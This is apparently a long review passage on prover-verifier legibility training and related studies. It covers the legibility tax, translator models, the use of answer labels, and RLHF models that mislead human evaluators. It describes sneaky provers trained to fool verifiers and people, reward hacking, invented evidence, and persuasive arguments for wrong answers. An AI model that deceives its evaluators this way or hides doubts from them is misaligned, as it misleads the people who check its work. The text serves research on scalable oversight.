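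With a verifier at 0.0001, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. On the problem about Shawna's father, one of these provers began by repeatedly saying it would introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then calculated 3 × 5 as 190, turned the ages into sums of money and concluded that the father paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to judge solutions at all, in which case training a prover against it does not reward coherent solutions.

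When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to judge and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A large verifier may also follow solutions that are too difficult for people, which would put less pressure on the prover to write clearly.

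Poor settings might also explain the failures at either end. With the main reward, the researchers tuned the mixture of earlier solutions only for the verifier at 0.001 and used the same mixture for all the others. This weakens the evidence that the failures reflect a natural limit. The same range may not apply to other models or harder problems.

### What the human reviewers did

None of these tests shows whether people find the solutions easier to judge, so Kirchner and colleagues showed 75 paid contractors solutions the helpful prover wrote at the end of each round. The contractors also saw solutions from the starting model and from two stages of the model trained only for correctness. All the problems came from the GSM8K test set, which the researchers had kept out of training.

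For every problem, the researchers generated 128 solutions from each prover and tried to pick one right and one wrong. In each round, they excluded the problems that produced only right or only wrong solutions, which were about a third of the total. They assigned the rest to reviewers at random, but balanced the number of right and wrong solutions each reviewer saw from every source.

Reviewers had 45 seconds to judge whether the whole solution was valid, without paper, a calculator or the internet. If they ran out of time, they had to guess from what they had read. The researchers paid them for completing the work, didn't tell them whether their judgements were right, and limited each person to four hours to reduce the effects of practice and fatigue. They excluded four reviewers who did no better than chance. The study collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person recruited.

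Reviewers checked solutions from later provers more accurately and quickly than those from earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues publish the results for each round only as graphs. By the end of training, the prover's solutions were about as legible as the starting model's, and it was substantially more accurate than that model, though still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness.

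The training therefore preserved legibility more than it improved it. If legibility rose over the rounds and ended level with the starting model, the provers from earlier rounds must have been harder to check than the starting model. Preserving legibility is still useful, because training only for correctness made solutions much harder to judge.

OpenAI's example of the changing style is consistent with this. The starting model finds the age of Shawna's father in two short lines. The round 5 prover's solution uses the same two multiplications but writes out each relationship first. It also includes a line about calculating Aliya's age, which the problem already provides. The later solution is more explicit, but it is hard to argue that the first one needed improvement.

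In the main comparison, people did better on later rounds, and random assignment makes practice an unlikely explanation. Excluding some problems probably makes the result more impressive, because the remaining problems tend to be harder in later rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether reviewers caught more of the wrong solutions or just rejected fewer of the right ones. The solutions also came from one series of rounds with one size of verifier. Thousands of judgements measure those provers precisely, but they can't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

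### The earlier pilot study

The main study didn't include the sneaky prover. All the evidence on how people judge its solutions comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 75 | 10 |
| Time limit | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Order of solutions | Random | Earliest rounds first, over a month |
| Checkability training | Helpful prover, with a verifier at 0.001 of its compute | Sneaky prover; helpful prover with a verifier of equal size |
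| Other training | Starting model; correctness-only model | Provers rewarded only for the verifier's score |

The order of the pilot is a serious problem because practice or fatigue could explain any change between rounds. Reviewers were fairly good at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. Practice would normally make them more accurate, so it is unlikely to explain the fall, but fatigue might.

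The human evidence that an equally large verifier leads to illegible solutions also comes from the pilot. The pilot found no significant change in reviewers' accuracy over three rounds when the provers had no roles and were rewarded only with the verifier's score. With ten reviewers, it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

In their abstract, Kirchner and colleagues cite the main result and the sneaky result as signs that legibility training transfers to people, but they don't say that one of these results comes from the pilot.

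If the sneaky result is right, it suggests that a small verifier and a person share some weaknesses, which helps explain why training against the verifier might also benefit people. But the result is also worrying, because it means that training produced a model that was increasingly good at deceiving people. The small verifier learned from each new set of deceptive solutions, while the human reviewers got no feedback that would have helped them adapt.

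### Whether legibility to a small model carries over to people

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what was legible to a small model also seemed to be legible to people. In grade-school mathematics, a plausible reason is that a small model and a hurried person both have trouble when a solution combines several steps, but both can check a short line such as 3 × 3 = 9, so writing out the steps helps them both.

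The similarity has limits. One wrong solution from early in round 1, which the verifier scored highly, was for a problem about Alex, who makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. The solution discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it instead of calculating that he has 48 left. A person would reject this in a few seconds, but the verifier learned to reject such nonsense only because the sneaky prover produced it.

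The time limit also makes the reviewers weak checkers in an unusual way. Most adults could solve these problems with a few minutes and some paper, but someone checking an advanced proof may be unable to solve the problem in any amount of time. A format that helps reviewers confirm familiar arithmetic quickly might do little for a reader who doesn't know whether a step is allowed.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that the reader's own ability matters. They gave 19 undergraduates competition-style mathematics problems with proposed answers, with or without the model's working. The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers without the working and 80.9% with it. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the working helped. Zhu and colleagues think it added little to what the students could assess for themselves.

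Three commercial language models averaged 55% accuracy when they judged an answer immediately and 84.8% when they also saw its working. Some of this improvement would probably have appeared on a second attempt anyway, because the researchers had chosen 40 problems on which models judging immediately were right about half the time. The models reached 85% without seeing the working when they could reason briefly before judging.

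The study also measured agreement between the models and students using Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. With the working shown, κ was about 0.50. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for using models in place of human raters.

That seems too generous here. If a model is right 84.8% of the time and a student 80.9%, they will often agree because both are right. On an even mixture of right and wrong answers, κ would be about 0.43 even if their mistakes were unrelated. The observed agreement is only a little higher than that. Training against a small verifier relies on the same solutions misleading both, and this agreement is weak evidence that they do.

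There is better evidence that legibility carries over from one small model to another. Roytburg and colleagues ranked reasoning models by transfer utility, and the rankings from their two weak models had an average correlation of 0.90. A somewhat stronger model produced similar rankings. A prover that writes clearly for one small verifier may therefore be clear to others, at least when none of them is hostile.

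Text that helps a small model may not suit a person. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third of 12 for transfer utility, but in the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated its reasoning lowest of four kinds of text. They rated summaries and after-the-fact explanations higher, and correct reasoning generated by an algorithm highest. These are only ratings, however, and each participant saw just one kind of text.

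Kirchner and colleagues' main study supports a fairly narrow version of their claim. On easy problems with standard solutions, training against a small model produced solutions that hurried non-experts could judge about as well as those of the weaker model that training started from. Most work on the subject lacks such direct evidence about people. But the study doesn't establish that people could catch the errors of a model trying to fool them, or that the method would help them judge work they couldn't do themselves.

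### Attempts to repeat the experiment

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* includes the experiment closest to a replication. Kim and Lee trained two openly available models, Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, on a similar collection of grade-school problems. They used 8,000 problems for each model, far fewer than Kirchner and colleagues used.

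They also changed the method in several ways. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so that it wouldn't have to solve a problem before getting it wrong, and adjusted the verifier's scores to have the same spread for every problem. They found that training was too slow without these two changes. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, different prompts, and a verifier loss based on single solutions instead of comparisons.

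Some of the original pattern reappeared. In each of the first two rounds, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training. In round 4, the sneaky prover did not match the helpful prover's scores within the time allowed, and the researchers stopped there. The verifier may have become harder to fool, or the sneaky prover may have trained badly. The final helpful prover was much less accurate than a model that Kim and Lee had trained only for correctness.

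The experiment is a poor test of whether the original results depend on the size of the verifier. Qwen2-1.5B has about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, so the gap between them is probably much smaller than in the runs that worked for Kirchner and colleagues. Kim and Lee tried a smaller verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, in a preliminary run of their own version of the game, but saw only limited improvement in legibility, judging by the text itself. They didn't test either method on people.

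*SPC* (2025) borrows the idea of a sneaky model to train a critic that finds errors in individual steps, which Kirchner and colleagues' labels can't identify. In a game between two models, one inserts errors into single steps of a solution and the other, the critic, tries to detect them. To confirm that an altered step is wrong, the researchers have a model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They use the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. *SPC* doesn't test whether a prover's solutions become easier for people to check.

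Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the human study. In September 2026, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* still cited only the 2024 experiment for the finding that this kind of training helps people who are short of time.

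## The accuracy lost to legibility, and separating solving from explaining

Checkability training kept solutions readable, but the prover got more problems wrong than a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training only for correctness did. Kim and Lee read the published results as roughly 60% accuracy for the legible prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. These figures match OpenAI's statement if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

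On those figures, the legible model gives twice as many wrong answers, 40 in every 100 instead of 20. It could still mislead people less often. If readers missed half of the accurate model's errors but only a fifth of the legible model's, they would accept 10 wrong answers from the accurate model and 8 from the legible one. But the legible model would give them 20 fewer right answers.

The term "legibility tax" comes from the broader idea of an alignment tax, which is any lost performance, added resources or delay from making an AI system behave as people intend. The legibility tax is a performance tax (the model does worse at some task), one of three kinds that Jan Leike (2022) separates in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The other two are development taxes (such as researchers' time and computing costs) and time-to-deployment taxes (the work delays release).

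### Why the prover loses accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the prover may lose accuracy because it must use the same chain of thought to find the answer and to convince a weak reader. The correctness-only model had learned to solve each problem in several ways, which presumably helped it get the answer. A prover that has to convince a small verifier may not be able to do that. The main reward adds to the pressure to be convincing by penalising correct solutions that the verifier scores as less convincing than average.

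Another possible cause is interference between the helpful and sneaky roles, which share weights. The prover also gets less training in answering correctly, because each round starts afresh, may end early, and gives it the helpful role only half the time. A round of 4,000 steps therefore includes about 2,000 steps' worth of training in the helpful role, while every step trained the correctness-only model to answer correctly. The helpful prover was also still improving from round to round, so the loss of accuracy might have been smaller if training had continued.

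The experiments only partly separate these explanations. The prover trained against an equally large verifier became accurate even though its two roles still shared weights, so there is some evidence that shared weights aren't the main cause. But that run lasted a full 8,000 steps per round, and a larger verifier probably gives better feedback about which solutions are right, so the run can't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from writing for a weak reader and how much from too little training.

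A more direct test would train a prover only in the helpful role, against a verifier that has finished training, for as long as the correctness-only model was trained. Kirchner and colleagues trained provers only in the sneaky role, to attack the verifier, but don't report doing the same with the helpful role. They acknowledge that their measurement of the trade-off between accuracy and legibility may be too pessimistic.

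### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues propose training one model to find answers and a second to turn the first model's working into a justification people can read. This would protect accuracy and avoid putting pressure on the first model's chain of thought. They worry that such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee built a version in 2026 and called it a decoupled prover-verifier game.

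They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions. One of their sample problems concerns a librarian who recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks how many people borrowed in total. The answer is 168. The game has three roles besides the solver:

- The answer-preserving translator sees the problem and the solver's solution. It must write a clear solution that ends with the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right.
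- The sneaky translator also sees the recorded answer, 168, and must argue convincingly for a different one, such as 126.
- The verifier sees the problem and a translation, and estimates whether the translation's answer is correct. It learns from labelled examples of both kinds of translation.

Training alternates between the verifier and the model that tries to convince it, as in the original method. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds, giving each round's translations twice the weight of the previous round's in the verifier's training data.

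Let $s$ be the solver's solution, $\tau(s)$ the answer-preserving translation and $\tau'(s,y)$ the sneaky one. The translator's reward in the theory is

$$R_T=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\left[r\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\mathbb{1}_{\text{same}}(s,\tau(s))\big)\right]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\left[r\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),1-\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,\tau'(s,y))\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{same}}$ is 1 if the translation keeps the solver's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The function $r$ obeys the same two conditions as in the original game. The important change is in the first half, which used to require the correct answer and now requires the solver's.

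Under their theorem, a verifier and a translator are in equilibrium with some sneaky translator exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the pair is complete and sound. Completeness here has Kim and Lee's weaker meaning, which applies only where the answer is right. Unlike the original theorem, which describes a prover that never makes mistakes, this one allows for a solver that does. If the solver gives the wrong answer 126, both translators try to get it past the verifier. A perfect verifier gives both of them 0, and neither can do better.

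The new theorem otherwise depends on the same unrealistic assumptions as the old one.

### The reward when the solver is wrong

The reward that Kim and Lee used in training differs from the one in their theorem. For each solution, they sample four translations and rescale the verifier's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A translation gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its score is no better than average. The reward for the others depends on whether the solver was right. The table gives an example with four invented translations that all keep the solver's answer.

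| Adjusted score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

In the theorem, a more convincing translation always gets a higher reward if it keeps the solver's answer, but in training, a translation with an above-average score is penalised for being convincing when the solver is wrong. This safeguard seems sensible, since a translator shouldn't get good at defending mistakes.

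But the safeguard is weak because, with only four translations, an adjusted score can't exceed about 1.7. Even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer is therefore penalized less than a translation that scores below average. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three, which in the right-hand column makes the top two translations more likely and the bottom two less likely.

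A competent verifier would probably give a low score to a translation that made the solver's mistake obvious, so training would discourage such translations. Correcting the mistake wouldn't avoid a penalty, because the translator also loses 2 points for changing the answer.

### Results on grade-school problems

Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 problems, using the same starting models as in their version of the original game.

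| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers in the whole test. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.9%, a difference of one problem, which is effectively no loss.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the translator didn't have to solve anything. Its instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. The translator also played two roles and stopped training early in some rounds. If this damaged its mathematical ability, its accuracy would hardly change, since it only had to copy a number. The design therefore avoids the possible causes of the tax but doesn't show which of them mattered.

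The comparison with 22.3% probably exaggerates the advantage. That prover kept only about 27% of the improvement from correctness-only training, compared with about half in the original experiment. Its training ended after four rounds, and Kim and Lee point out that it had to write its proof without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy. A single model that reasoned privately first might do much better, which would make a separate translator unnecessary.

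Using a translator leaves accuracy unchanged but takes more computation. Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computation needed to restore the lost performance, so always running a model twice counts as a 100% tax. Here the translator is as large as the solver, so if it writes as much text, producing an answer takes roughly twice the computation. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market. A developer could reduce the extra computation by translating only the solutions someone wants to check.

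### Whether the translations are easier to check

Accuracy doesn't measure whether the system made solutions easier to check, which was its purpose. Without a human study, there is little evidence on this. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They don't report how often the final verifier accepts wrong answers.

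The published example, the librarian problem, is not encouraging. The answer-preserving translation from round 8 includes yesterday's 42 books and the calculation of today's 126, but the final answer, 168, appears without the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two numbers and ends with 126 as the answer. Because both leave out the addition, a reader has to notice that the question is about the total and do the sum to check either answer.

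The solver's own solution and the translation from before training both included 42 + 126 = 168, so the trained translator removed a useful step. Most adults could supply it easily, and one example can't show how often this happens. But the example is supposed to illustrate an improvement, and it suggests that shorter solutions aren't necessarily easier to check.

The solver's solution was also clear to begin with, so the example gives no sign that correctness-only training had made the solver hard to follow. A translator would be most useful for a solver like Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model, whose later solutions people could hardly understand. The experiment, which used small models from 2023 and 2024, is therefore weak evidence about whether a translator could make an unintelligible solution understandable.

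### Whether a proof must show how the model found the answer

The main objection to a translator is that its proof may have little to do with how the solver reached the answer. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the final answer is the same, so the translator could discard the solver's argument and invent another.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to reason about logic problems in ordinary language and then write a complete formal proof in Lean. The model earned the reward for a verified proof only 14% of the time on one set of problems and 4% on another. Proofs that passed were typically a single command that left the work to Lean's automation and bore little resemblance to the reasoning before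 it.

Under the definition of legibility, someone who wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need to know how the model found it. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the problem, a one-line proof establishes the answer as firmly as a long one.

The librarian problem tests both positions well, because Kim and Lee's solver gave the wrong answer, 126, before its training. If it had still answered 126 afterwards, the translator would have had to produce an argument for that answer, either by repeating the solver's error or by finding a more persuasive one. A sound verifier would reject both arguments, since any argument for 126 must contain an error or leave a gap. The reader wouldn't need to know which error the solver had made, so the reply succeeds in this case.

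The objection is stronger if the verifier is sometimes fooled. The solver might have written that it wasn't sure whether the question meant today's books or the total. A reader who saw that doubt would have a reason to look again, but training a translator to be convincing rewards leaving it out. The reader would then see a confident argument for 126 and have less reason to suspect it than if they had read the solver's own words.

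If a solver is right 57% of the time, 43 of every 100 translations support a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, about 7% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, that rises to 27%. The case for ignoring how the solver reasoned therefore depends heavily on the false acceptance rate, which the results don't include.

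Even a correct proof can mislead people about the solver's ability. If the solver memorized the answer from its training data, the translator could still write a valid derivation of it. That derivation would justify accepting the answer, but not concluding that the solver could handle a similar problem that wasn't in its training data.

A developer could keep the solver's original working alongside the translation. Most readers would need only the translation, but someone who doubted an answer could look for hesitations or signs of cheating in the original. Separating the two models helps preserve these signs, because the solver is never rewarded for making its reasoning look good to the verifier. The original would be useful only if a person or a monitoring model could understand it.

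Outsiders can't make this comparison for the commercial models that Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out of their study, because the developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A user can check the argument in a summary, but can't tell whether it omits a doubt from the original reasoning.

### Improving the reasoning without a translator

A translator is less necessary if training can make the original reasoning clearer without reducing accuracy. Yu and colleagues used additional rewards that seemed to do this, but a model might earn such a reward by copying the question into its reasoning. To check for this, they removed any paraphrase of the question and measured again, and still found an improvement.

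In a separate experiment, they chose eight tasks on which correctness-only training had left the reasoning almost useless to another model. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on reasoning from o3-mini, a stronger model prompted to explain its steps as if teaching a student. With 512 examples, about 75% of traces contained enough information to determine an answer, compared with less than 10% without the examples. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

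The higher accuracy would be a negative legibility tax if the clearer reasoning caused it. But the examples also taught the model methods for solving the problems, and that alone could explain the improvement. The experiment also didn't include anything like a sneaky prover, so it doesn't show that wrong answers became easier to catch.

Training with formal checks has had mixed effects on accuracy. *VeriLogic* (2026), which uses Lean to guide a model's training on logic problems, reports small average gains when the model answers immediately and larger ones when it writes out its reasoning. In the experiment that required complete Lean proofs, accuracy was lower than with training only for correct answers. One likely reason is that the model rarely wrote an acceptable proof, so it got little useful feedback. The accuracy lost to legibility seems to depend partly on whether the model can already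 produce the form the checker requires.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) addresses the objection about invented proofs more directly. It describes training a model so that the information that determines its answer passes through the written reasoning instead of straight from the question to the answer. Its results suggest this can make reasoning more faithful. A reader could then trust the reasoning more as a record of how the model reached its answer, but might still find it too long or difficult to check.

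## What correct-answer labels do in training

Kim and Lee's translator never has to find the right answer, but they still needed correct-answer labels to train the verifier that judges it. Kirchner and colleagues use these labels in four ways, and losing or corrupting them would cause different problems in each.

| Use of the label | What it provides | If there is no label | If the label is wrong |
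|---|---|---|---|
| Training the verifier | Marks each example solution right or wrong | The verifier can learn only from indirect signs, such as whether several solutions agree | The verifier learns to accept the recorded mistake and reject the right answer |
| Rewarding the prover | Shows whether a solution fits the helpful or sneaky role | The prover can earn a reward only by being convincing | The helpful prover learns to defend a mistake, and the sneaky prover earns rewards for right answers |
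| Balancing the examples | Lets developers show the verifier as many wrong solutions as right ones | One kind can crowd out the other | Right solutions end up among the examples of wrong ones |
| Measuring success | Gives the accuracy and the false acceptance rate, and shows when to end a round | Nobody can tell a clearer prover from a more deceptive one | Mistakes in the labels look like mistakes by the verifier |

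Balancing matters more than it might seem. If 95% of a prover's solutions are right, a verifier that accepts everything is right 95% of the time and has little reason to learn more. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier avoids this because it learns by comparing a right solution with a wrong one, but then it may run short of comparisons. If a share $p$ of the solutions to a problem are right, the share of random pairs that contain one of each is

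$$2p(1-p)$$

This is half of all pairs when $p$ is 0.5, but only 9.5% when $p$ is 0.95.

The balance of right and wrong solutions also shifts as a model improves. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the solutions were wrong early in training and right later, so the researchers put equal numbers of each in every batch.

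### Using the same labels to train solving or judging

Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows that a label's effect depends on what the developer uses it for. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both copies learned from the same set of problems and recorded answers. The researchers then tested how accurately each copy judged a different model's solutions.

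| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging them. This is true of the two smaller models, but the largest improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge, so the conclusion may not hold for larger models.

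Learning to judge did help with solving. On six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge averaged 38.4%, against 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. A hurried reader would probably find the shorter solutions easier to check, although the researchers didn't test this. This result suggests that labels can improve a prover without directly rewarding its answers. But here the same network solved and judged, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' verifier is a separate, much smaller model that can help the prover only through its scores.

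### Rewarding the prover only for its score

Kirchner and colleagues removed labels from the prover's reward but kept them for everything else. In this variant, which they call iterative goodharting, the prover has no helpful or sneaky role, and its reward is the verifier's score.

The prover eventually produces wrong solutions that the verifier scores too highly, and the prover's accuracy collapses. The researchers end the round when that accuracy falls below 20%. They then collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every stage of the round and add them to the verifier's training data for the next round.

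The verifiers became somewhat more robust. Provers generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, though not consistently when the verifier had 0.1% of the prover's compute. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most. The verifiers also got better at picking a right solution from a balanced set, but they didn't always become harder for attackers trained with the role-based rewards to fool.

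Larger verifiers also led to provers with higher peak accuracy. This makes sense because a verifier trained on labels gives scores that contain some of the information from those labels. If the verifier were good enough, the prover wouldn't need labels of its own.

There is no evidence that the solutions became easier for people to judge. The only human test was the small, flawed pilot, which found no significant change.

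The experiment is only a partial test of training without labels. Removing the label from the reward also removed the sneaky prover, because its training needs the label to identify wrong answers, so either change could explain the weaker results. The researchers also used labels to decide when to stop each round. Without labels, a developer would have seen the verifier's scores rise but not the prover's accuracy collapse, and might have mistaken the rising scores for progress.

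### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Even an accurate label covers only the final answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of problems, getting all of those right, and guesses on the other 40%. If each problem has $k$ possible answers, the share of its right answers that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{0.4/k}{0.6+0.4/k}$$

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems and guesses at random on the rest. With four options per problem, it gets 70% right, 10% by luck, so one in seven of its right answers is a lucky guess. With two options, the share is one in four. If the answer is a number and the model guesses among 1,000 plausible values, the share is about one in 1,500.

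Luck matters more on hard problems. If the model reasons soundly on only 20% of four-option problems, half of its right answers are guesses.

A lucky guess gives the verifier an example of bad reasoning marked as right. In the first four-option example, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, one unsound solution in eight has a right answer. If a verifier can recognise unsound reasoning but doesn't know the answers, the best score for it to give unsound reasoning is therefore 1/8 instead of 0. It still scores sound reasoning much higher, so a moderate amount of luck narrows the gap between the two scores without reversing their order.

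Lucky guesses could do more harm in Kirchner and colleagues' training, because their verifier learns by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. If the model in the example always solves the problems it understands, only the problems where it guesses will have both right and wrong solutions. The verifier would then compare only lucky guesses with unlucky ones, and would learn nothing about sound reasoning.

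Real models are less consistent than this, but the example shows another benefit of the sneaky prover. It writes wrong solutions to problems the model can solve, so the verifier can compare them with correct ones.

A prover that doesn't know the answer can also guess correctly by luck. Under the reward that puts correctness first, a guess among four options has an expected reward of $V/4-1.5$, where $V$ is the verifier's score, so the prover does better on average by making its guess more convincing.

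A model can rarely guess the numerical answer to a grade-school problem, which is one reason Kirchner and colleagues' results may look better than those from a multiple-choice test would. It can still reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, or by remembering the answer and inventing the working.

### Labels on individual steps

One remedy is to have people mark each step of a solution. In the four-option example, they would reject the lucky guesses along with the unlucky ones, and the verifier could learn to give unsound reasoning a score of 0. Kirchner and colleagues cite *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), by Lightman and others, as an example, but describe such supervision as expensive. A program can compare a final answer with a record instantly, whereas a person marking an eight-step solution has to make eight judgements.

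*SPC* tests a step by having a model continue from it. This method avoids some of this cost but works best when answers are hard to guess. On a question with four options, a model continuing from a hopeless step would still be right about a quarter of the time. *SPC* requires that an altered step never lead to the right answer. With eight continuations, a hopeless step would pass that test only about one time in ten.

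Step labels can also miss mistakes that a final-answer label would catch. In the sneaky translation of the librarian problem, a person marking the steps would find nothing wrong. The mistake is the missing addition, which is obvious when someone compares the answer, 126, with the recorded 168.

It would be better to use both final-answer labels and step labels where possible. Final answers are easy to check on every problem, and a smaller number of step labels would show how often right answers come from bad reasoning.

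### When human approval replaces correctness

For tasks with no answer key, an obvious alternative is to reward whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks that do have labels, so that they could measure how often people were wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model.)

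In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or one trained on general preferences between chatbot responses.

In a programming task, each program the model wrote had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average. In a pilot, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

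They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could refer to the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
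| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The false acceptance rates include only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which problems it failed.

The evaluators don't seem to have been careless. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Some wrong programs also passed every test the evaluators tried. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

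Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than the models trained for approval. Kirchner and colleagues found that correctness-only training makes solutions harder to judge. Both findings can be true, because training for correctness can make a model's work less clear than it was before training, but still less misleading than training for approval would.

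### Problems with the reading experiment

The reading results are much weaker evidence than they first appeared to be. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that, for about 86–88% of the questions, the model didn't have enough text to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

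When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, prompted it to reason step by step, and gave it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues blame the reward hacking entirely on the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. By their definition, this isn't reward hacking, so the change of model or prompt must have mattered too.

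They also didn't repeat the human study, so their experiment can't show whether a model that is right 72% of the time makes its remaining mistakes more convincing than before. They tested only one of the three settings. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, since training cut short about 35% of the prompts and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

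Wen and colleagues told their critics that they deliberately limited the judge's information, because people evaluating a model's work often can't check everything. This is true of many real reviewers. But the paper doesn't mention these limits and presents its training as standard practice, so readers couldn't know how little information the judge had.

I think the critique makes the experiment more informative about labels. Training with a reward model that lacked the passage encouraged arguments that merely sounded right. When a reward model trained on general preferences had the passage, accuracy improved by 23 points, even though the reward used no answer key. Approval may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a label when the judge has and understands the relevant evidence, but someone judging a research plan may lack both the evidence and the ability to understand it.

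### How persuasive current models are

Human approval becomes a worse substitute for a label as models get better at persuading people of things that aren't true. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested this directly using quiz questions with two possible answers. They randomly told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, much like a prover with helpful and sneaky roles. (Some questions were forecasts, for which the researchers gave it recent trends instead of the answer.)

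People got 70.2% of the questions right when working alone, 82.4% when the model argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who were paid bonuses for persuading others, had smaller effects in both directions. Although participants knew that their partner might not be helpful, those talking to the model were more confident on average (78.9%) than those working alone (66.5%).

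The participants couldn't look anything up, and trivia questions don't usually involve an argument they could check step by step, so they had little to rely on except the persuader. Well-written solutions to mathematics problems should protect readers better from being misled, because readers can check the steps.

Newer models can be more persuasive than highly skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about political issues, the models shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, which used conversations about something else as a baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

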